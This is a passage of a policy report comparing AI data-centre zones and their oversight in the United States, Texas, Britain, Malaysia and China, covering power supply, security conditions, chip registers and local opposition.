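| Who can block a site? | State utility regulators | Network operators, planners and ministers | Malaysian ministries, and Washington through chip licences | Central and provincial government; residents have little say |
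| What exists by late 2026? | Deals at three sites, with Paducah due in 2031 or 2032 | Designated zones, many waiting for power | 55 of 117 approved projects operating nationally | Dozens of working data centres in the province |

### Federal land in the United States

In January 2025 President Biden's Executive Order 14141 directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for frontier AI data centres. The leases carried security conditions, including an assessment of how models developed there would affect national security, and operators had to supply enough clean power for their own needs. IFP later proposed a similar exchange for its Special Compute Zones. In July 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14318 revoked the January order. It kept the plan to open federal land and speed up permits but dropped the security conditions.

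Those conditions therefore no longer exist as a general rule. The Energy Department can still write security terms into each lease, which suits the purpose well because a landlord keeps some power over a tenant after the building opens. But there is little sign of a common standard. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) found in June that no federal rule requires clearances or background checks for people with access to AI data centres. By then, the administration had not yet produced the high-security standards for military and intelligence computing that it had promised in its AI Action Plan.

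The department invited proposals for 16 of its sites in April 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had chosen partners for three former nuclear sites: Portsmouth in Ohio, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was also on the list. The department praised two locations there in October 2025, but by August 2026 it was not accepting the proposals it had requested for them, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

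Paducah is the best documented of the three. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and run a $100 billion, 1.8 GW campus on land where the government enriched uranium until 2013. That is about $56 billion per gigawatt, within the range that Nvidia's chief executive gave investors. In a joint statement quoted in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, the partners stress that the old plant left behind transmission lines, water supply, fibre connections and roads. They promise 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation resources", but 2.6 GW of that is batteries, which only store electricity. The steady supply is 2 GW of gas, about a tenth more than the campus can draw, so the campus will probably need the regional grid when a large turbine is out of service.

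Kentucky has a say in the project even though the federal government owns the land. The state's utility regulators must approve the power supply agreement, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). The campus will also share the site with a nuclear clean-up that the department expects to finish in 2065. Decontamination crews will come and go throughout the life of the data centre, which makes it harder to control who gets near the buildings.

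Portsmouth is much larger and less certain. The plan is for a 10 GW data centre, twice IFP's minimum for a zone, with 9.2 GW of new gas plants. Japan has committed $33.3 billion to the gas plants. At Nvidia's prices, the data centre would cost another $500 billion to $600 billion, so the announced funding covers only a small part of the project. The turbine maker GE Vernova is a prospective partner, which might help the site get turbines sooner.

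The federal programme therefore gives companies much of the help that IFP wanted to offer, but has published no security requirements in return. It has also been slow to produce working sites. The Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, and the partners say 2032, at least six years after the department first asked for proposals.

### The pause in Texas

Texas has the fastest-growing data centre market in the United States and a reputation for letting companies build. But on 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every project in the queue.

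Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 GW of new connections, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Record demand on the Texas grid, set in July, was 91 GW. Many of the requests are speculative, but building even a tenth of the requested data-centre capacity would add about 43 GW of demand, nearly half that record. Abbott also complained that some data centres had failed to complete a compulsory survey of their water and power use, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

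The audit covers each project's finances, public subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbours and ownership. Abbott said projects that failed to meet the requirements must be refused a connection, but he did not say what counts as meeting them. The National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warns that two similar projects could get different decisions without their developers knowing why. The pause had no end date. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW American site about $550 million, so a 1 GW site would lose roughly $460 million for each month of delay.

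Sites outside ERCOT's area and sites that rely entirely on their own generators may be exempt from the pause, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Neither exception depends on who owns the land or how quickly the federal government issued a permit, so a specially designated site that needed power from ERCOT would have to wait like any other site.

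Even after a site is connected to the grid, its right to power is limited. Under a 2025 Texas law, utilities that have to cut off customers during a power shortage must include large users that are not critical and were connected after the end of that year. Training can resume after a power cut if the tenant saves the partly trained weights often enough, but the chips sit idle until power returns. According to POWER, the law also requires developers to disclose whether they have filed similar connection requests elsewhere in Texas.

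There is good reason to doubt that the pause will last or change much. A law firm writing in the National Law Review thinks it could help well-funded projects by removing speculative ones from the queue, and *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers question whether the audits will curb growth. The pause still matters to investors because a governor who had welcomed data centres was able to freeze over 1,800 projects with a letter.

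### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British programme deals with the grid directly. Local authorities, data centre developers and energy companies can propose AI Growth Zones, and the government assesses the proposals partly on technical feasibility. According to CMS's *Powering AI Growth*, applicants must show that they can get at least 500 MW of power by 2030, as well as land, water and a route to planning permission. The government chose Culham, in Oxfordshire, as the first zone and has since added others, including zones in North Wales, north-east England and Scotland.

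*Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the support package. Zones can get grid capacity freed by projects that drop out of the queue, and the network can also reserve future capacity for them. The government is exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines. Ministers can take over a planning application from a local council, but the package does not include the automatic approvals that CMS had discussed based on earlier reports.

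From April 2027, data centres in some zones will also pay less for electricity, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where the grid cannot always carry all the wind power. The government says this could save a 500 MW site up to £80 million a year, and that the whole package could bring power up to five years sooner. Carnegie's figure for an American site, scaled up to 500 MW, implies that a year's delay costs about $2.75 billion, some 25 times the maximum annual saving.

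None of these benefits depends on AI safety or on protecting model weights. An operator could receive all of them and train any model it wanted at a site that a competent criminal group could break into.

The first security condition came a year later, from a different policy. On 28 October 2026 Andy Burnham's new government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a set of tests that "strategic" data centres must meet to get extra help. The tests cover energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. To pass the security test, operators must provide secure computing for public services, share information with the National Cyber Security Centre and exceed baseline cyber standards, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* adds that they should take part in government exercises on which essential services to prioritise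 during a disruption.

The test is mostly about keeping hospitals and ministries online. Better cyber standards would also make model weights harder to steal, but they would not limit training or give any outside authority the right to inspect it. The covenant is policy rather than law, and the government has not decided which data centres count as strategic, so it is unclear whether every site in a growth zone would have to comply.

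Power remains the main obstacle. Data centres account for about 73 GW of the British connection queue, while the country's peak demand in 2025 was about 45 GW. The government wants 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, three times the capacity of all existing British data centres. To discourage speculation, the energy regulator Ofgem has proposed that developers put up £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which they would lose if they abandoned the project. A 500 MW site would require £119 million to £356 million.

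Ministers' support has not been enough to bypass the queue for grid connections. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promoted a planned AI data centre at Loughton, in Essex, that needed only 90 MW. The local network operator has since said it cannot supply the site until the early 2030s, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026), and in October Microsoft pulled out of a £2 billion deal there.

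Sites that already have a grid connection are doing better. QAI, the Qatari state company that Washington cleared to receive chips in November, is investing with Brookfield in a data centre at the Drax power station in northern England. EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026) reports that the first 100 MW could start by early 2028 because it will use the station's existing connection. Teesworks, a former industrial site in the north-east that was considered for a major AI data centre in 2025, has about 200 MW available now. ITPro's *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans* reports that a much bigger substation should follow by the end of 2029. Such a site would only just meet the growth zones' 500 MW requirement in time for 2030.

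Under the covenant, the government could also help transfer connection contracts that start before 2030 from other projects to strategic data centres. Legal 500 notes that nobody has explained whether the current holders would have to agree or would be compensated. A zone might get its connection several years sooner this way. But lenders rely on these contracts, and the next government could reassign the zone's own connection in the same way.

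### Johor and the Malaysian chip count

Malaysia has built data centres much faster, but its government knows less about who uses them. The country's main data centre hub is the state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore. Much of southern Johor lies in the Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone, which the two governments agreed in January 2025. Malaysia offers a 5 per cent corporate tax rate there for up to 15 years to companies that make new investments in listed industries, including parts of the AI supply chain. Data centres in the zone are still subject to national law and to American licences for their chips.

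By November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). All 117 could need up to 23.5 GW, and the pipeline with a secured electricity supply is 12.3 GW, about half of that. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants operators to pay for capacity they reserve but don't use, which should discourage speculative requests like those clogging the queues in Texas and Britain.

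On 12 November Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he said some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Malaysia had introduced controls on the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2025, but a border permit does not show what happens to chips inside the country.

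The planned register will cover only chips subject to American export controls, as The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports, so it would omit a cluster of Chinese chips. That makes sense if the purpose is to satisfy the US government, but it would be a serious omission in a zone meant to control training, because a model trained on Huawei's chips is no safer than one trained on American chips. The minister has not said whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could sell its newest chips and replace them with older ones without changing the total.

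Power readings would reveal only some of this. Just Security estimates that a 100 MW data centre holds about 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The same power could run about 63,000 H100s if a fifth of it went to cooling and other overheads. The GB300 site would have just over half as many chips but more computing power. Power readings are more useful for detecting when many chips are missing. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s in full use and the site draws 5 MW, more than half of the chips are either switched off or somewhere else.

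Customers are harder to track than chips. In late November Johari's ministry still had no details from operators about their Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the Jakarta Post, finds this understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Many Malaysian sites also offer colocation, in which the operator provides the building and power while tenants bring their own machines, so the operator may not know who ultimately uses the chips. A new zone could avoid the problem by requiring disclosure in every contract from the start, but Malaysia has to add it to contracts already signed.

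The Speedmatrix case shows how much Malaysia's government depended on information from abroad. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate it, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). By 18 November Malaysia was investigating. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, and Malaysia arranged to tell data centres not to host them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking the rules. Johari had fairly objected that Malaysia could not accuse a company without documents, but a working chip register might have provided some of that evidence.

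Malaysia also has strong reasons not to check data centres too closely. Data centres and cloud computing made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that, in the bank CIMB's worst case, the new American rules could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, a modest loss for a country growing at around 5 per cent. The losses would fall mainly on operators with Chinese customers, while most large builders work for American cloud companies. Stricter checks would therefore probably do little harm to Malaysia's economy, even if they seriously harmed some operators. However, the law on data centres is not due in parliament until 2027, and the American deadline for existing Chinese rentals is in February.

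### Guizhou and the move west

Since 2021, China's government has encouraged companies to process data from the crowded east coast in the west, where there is more land and renewable energy, under a policy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Guian New Area, a state development zone in Guizhou province, has become one of the main sites. Huawei's largest data centre is there, and Guizhou has dozens of others, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills*.

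Data centres in China are supposed to get 80 per cent of their power from renewable sources by the end of the decade, which is easier in the country's west. Officials also hope the centres will use wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste, but this can meet only part of their demand. Idle chips cost far more than power, so operators will also want to run them at night and on still days, when they will need another supply.

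The plan suits training better than inference, but Chinese towns near the coast are competing for the same business. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Shatian, a small town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island by 2030. The county of Jiashan, next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a centre for training AI models, with 15,000 petaflops of capacity, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, the centre matches about 15,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of capacity, the centre could perform 10²⁶ operations, the old American reporting threshold, in a little over six months.

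Some experts fear that this rush will leave China with more data centres than it needs. The evidence consists mostly of ambitious plans, and if demand for AI keeps growing, today's spare capacity may be in use within a few years. In the meantime, though, the chips would lose much of their value, and a local government that had borrowed to attract them would still owe the money. The competition also makes central supervision harder. Beijing can influence where data centres go, but if even a county can host a large training cluster, inspectors would have to cover many more places than a few western hubs.

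Guizhou is the closest thing to a long-running test of whether data centres enrich a poor region. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4 per cent a year over the past decade, but its wages grew more slowly than in all but one other province, according to DSET, a Taiwanese research institute. The province also had one of the heaviest debt burdens in China in 2024. Residents who spoke to reporters in July were more positive, and mentioned a new main road, two universities and jobs close to home.

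Both accounts could be right. Data centres bring a lot of investment but few jobs, so they can raise output without raising wages much. But DSET's comparison cannot show how much of this is due to data centres. Guizhou was already one of China's poorest provinces, and its wages might have grown even more slowly without them. Its debt also paid for roads and other infrastructure that doesn't only serve data centres. The residents' praise also calls for caution, because China tightly controls dissent, especially about central government policy.

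### What residents can stop

Residents have few ways to stop a data centre in Guian, but in the United States opposition has spread across party lines and now affects where companies build. The Trump administration is using federal land partly to get round this opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). This works against a local zoning board, but much less well against a state that controls the grid. It also doesn't win over people who live nearby, and near Paducah a new group called Protect McCracken County is already raising questions about the project.

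The job figures make the neighbours' objections easy to understand. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) projects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. That is $167 million of investment for each permanent job. Six hundred jobs will probably not win over residents who fear higher electricity bills, which explains why the partners emphasise that they will pay for the power plant themselves.

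A few opponents have turned to violence. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other equipment outside data centres. Such attacks are far rarer than lawsuits and planning objections, but a site built against strong local opposition will need more protection. Its power lines also run for miles through land that its guards do not control.

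Britain is trying to win local consent with money. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, a local tax on commercial property, from their growth zones for 25 years. The government expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year per site. That is a significant sum for a small council, but at most about 0.05 per cent of the cost of a 500 MW AI data centre. Under the covenant, developers of strategic sites must also agree a local investment plan with the community. The amount they must offer is still undecided, and a developer will have less reason to be generous once it has secured its grid connection.

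The AI Now Institute, by contrast, wants American states to exclude data centres from existing special economic zone laws that offer tax breaks. This would not help residents whose main complaints are about noise, water or electricity bills. Addressing those complaints requires conditions on how the site operates, which a state can impose with or without a zone.

Such conditions can also help with control, although model weights are rarely among residents' concerns. The Texas audit covers each data centre's owners and peak power use, and strategic British sites will have to report their energy use every year. An authority could compare these figures with a chip register or an operator's billing records, as Malaysia hopes to do. The figures are too coarse to reveal a particular training run, but they come from ordinary regulators with the power to refuse a connection. They would also cover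 sites that never apply to join a zone.
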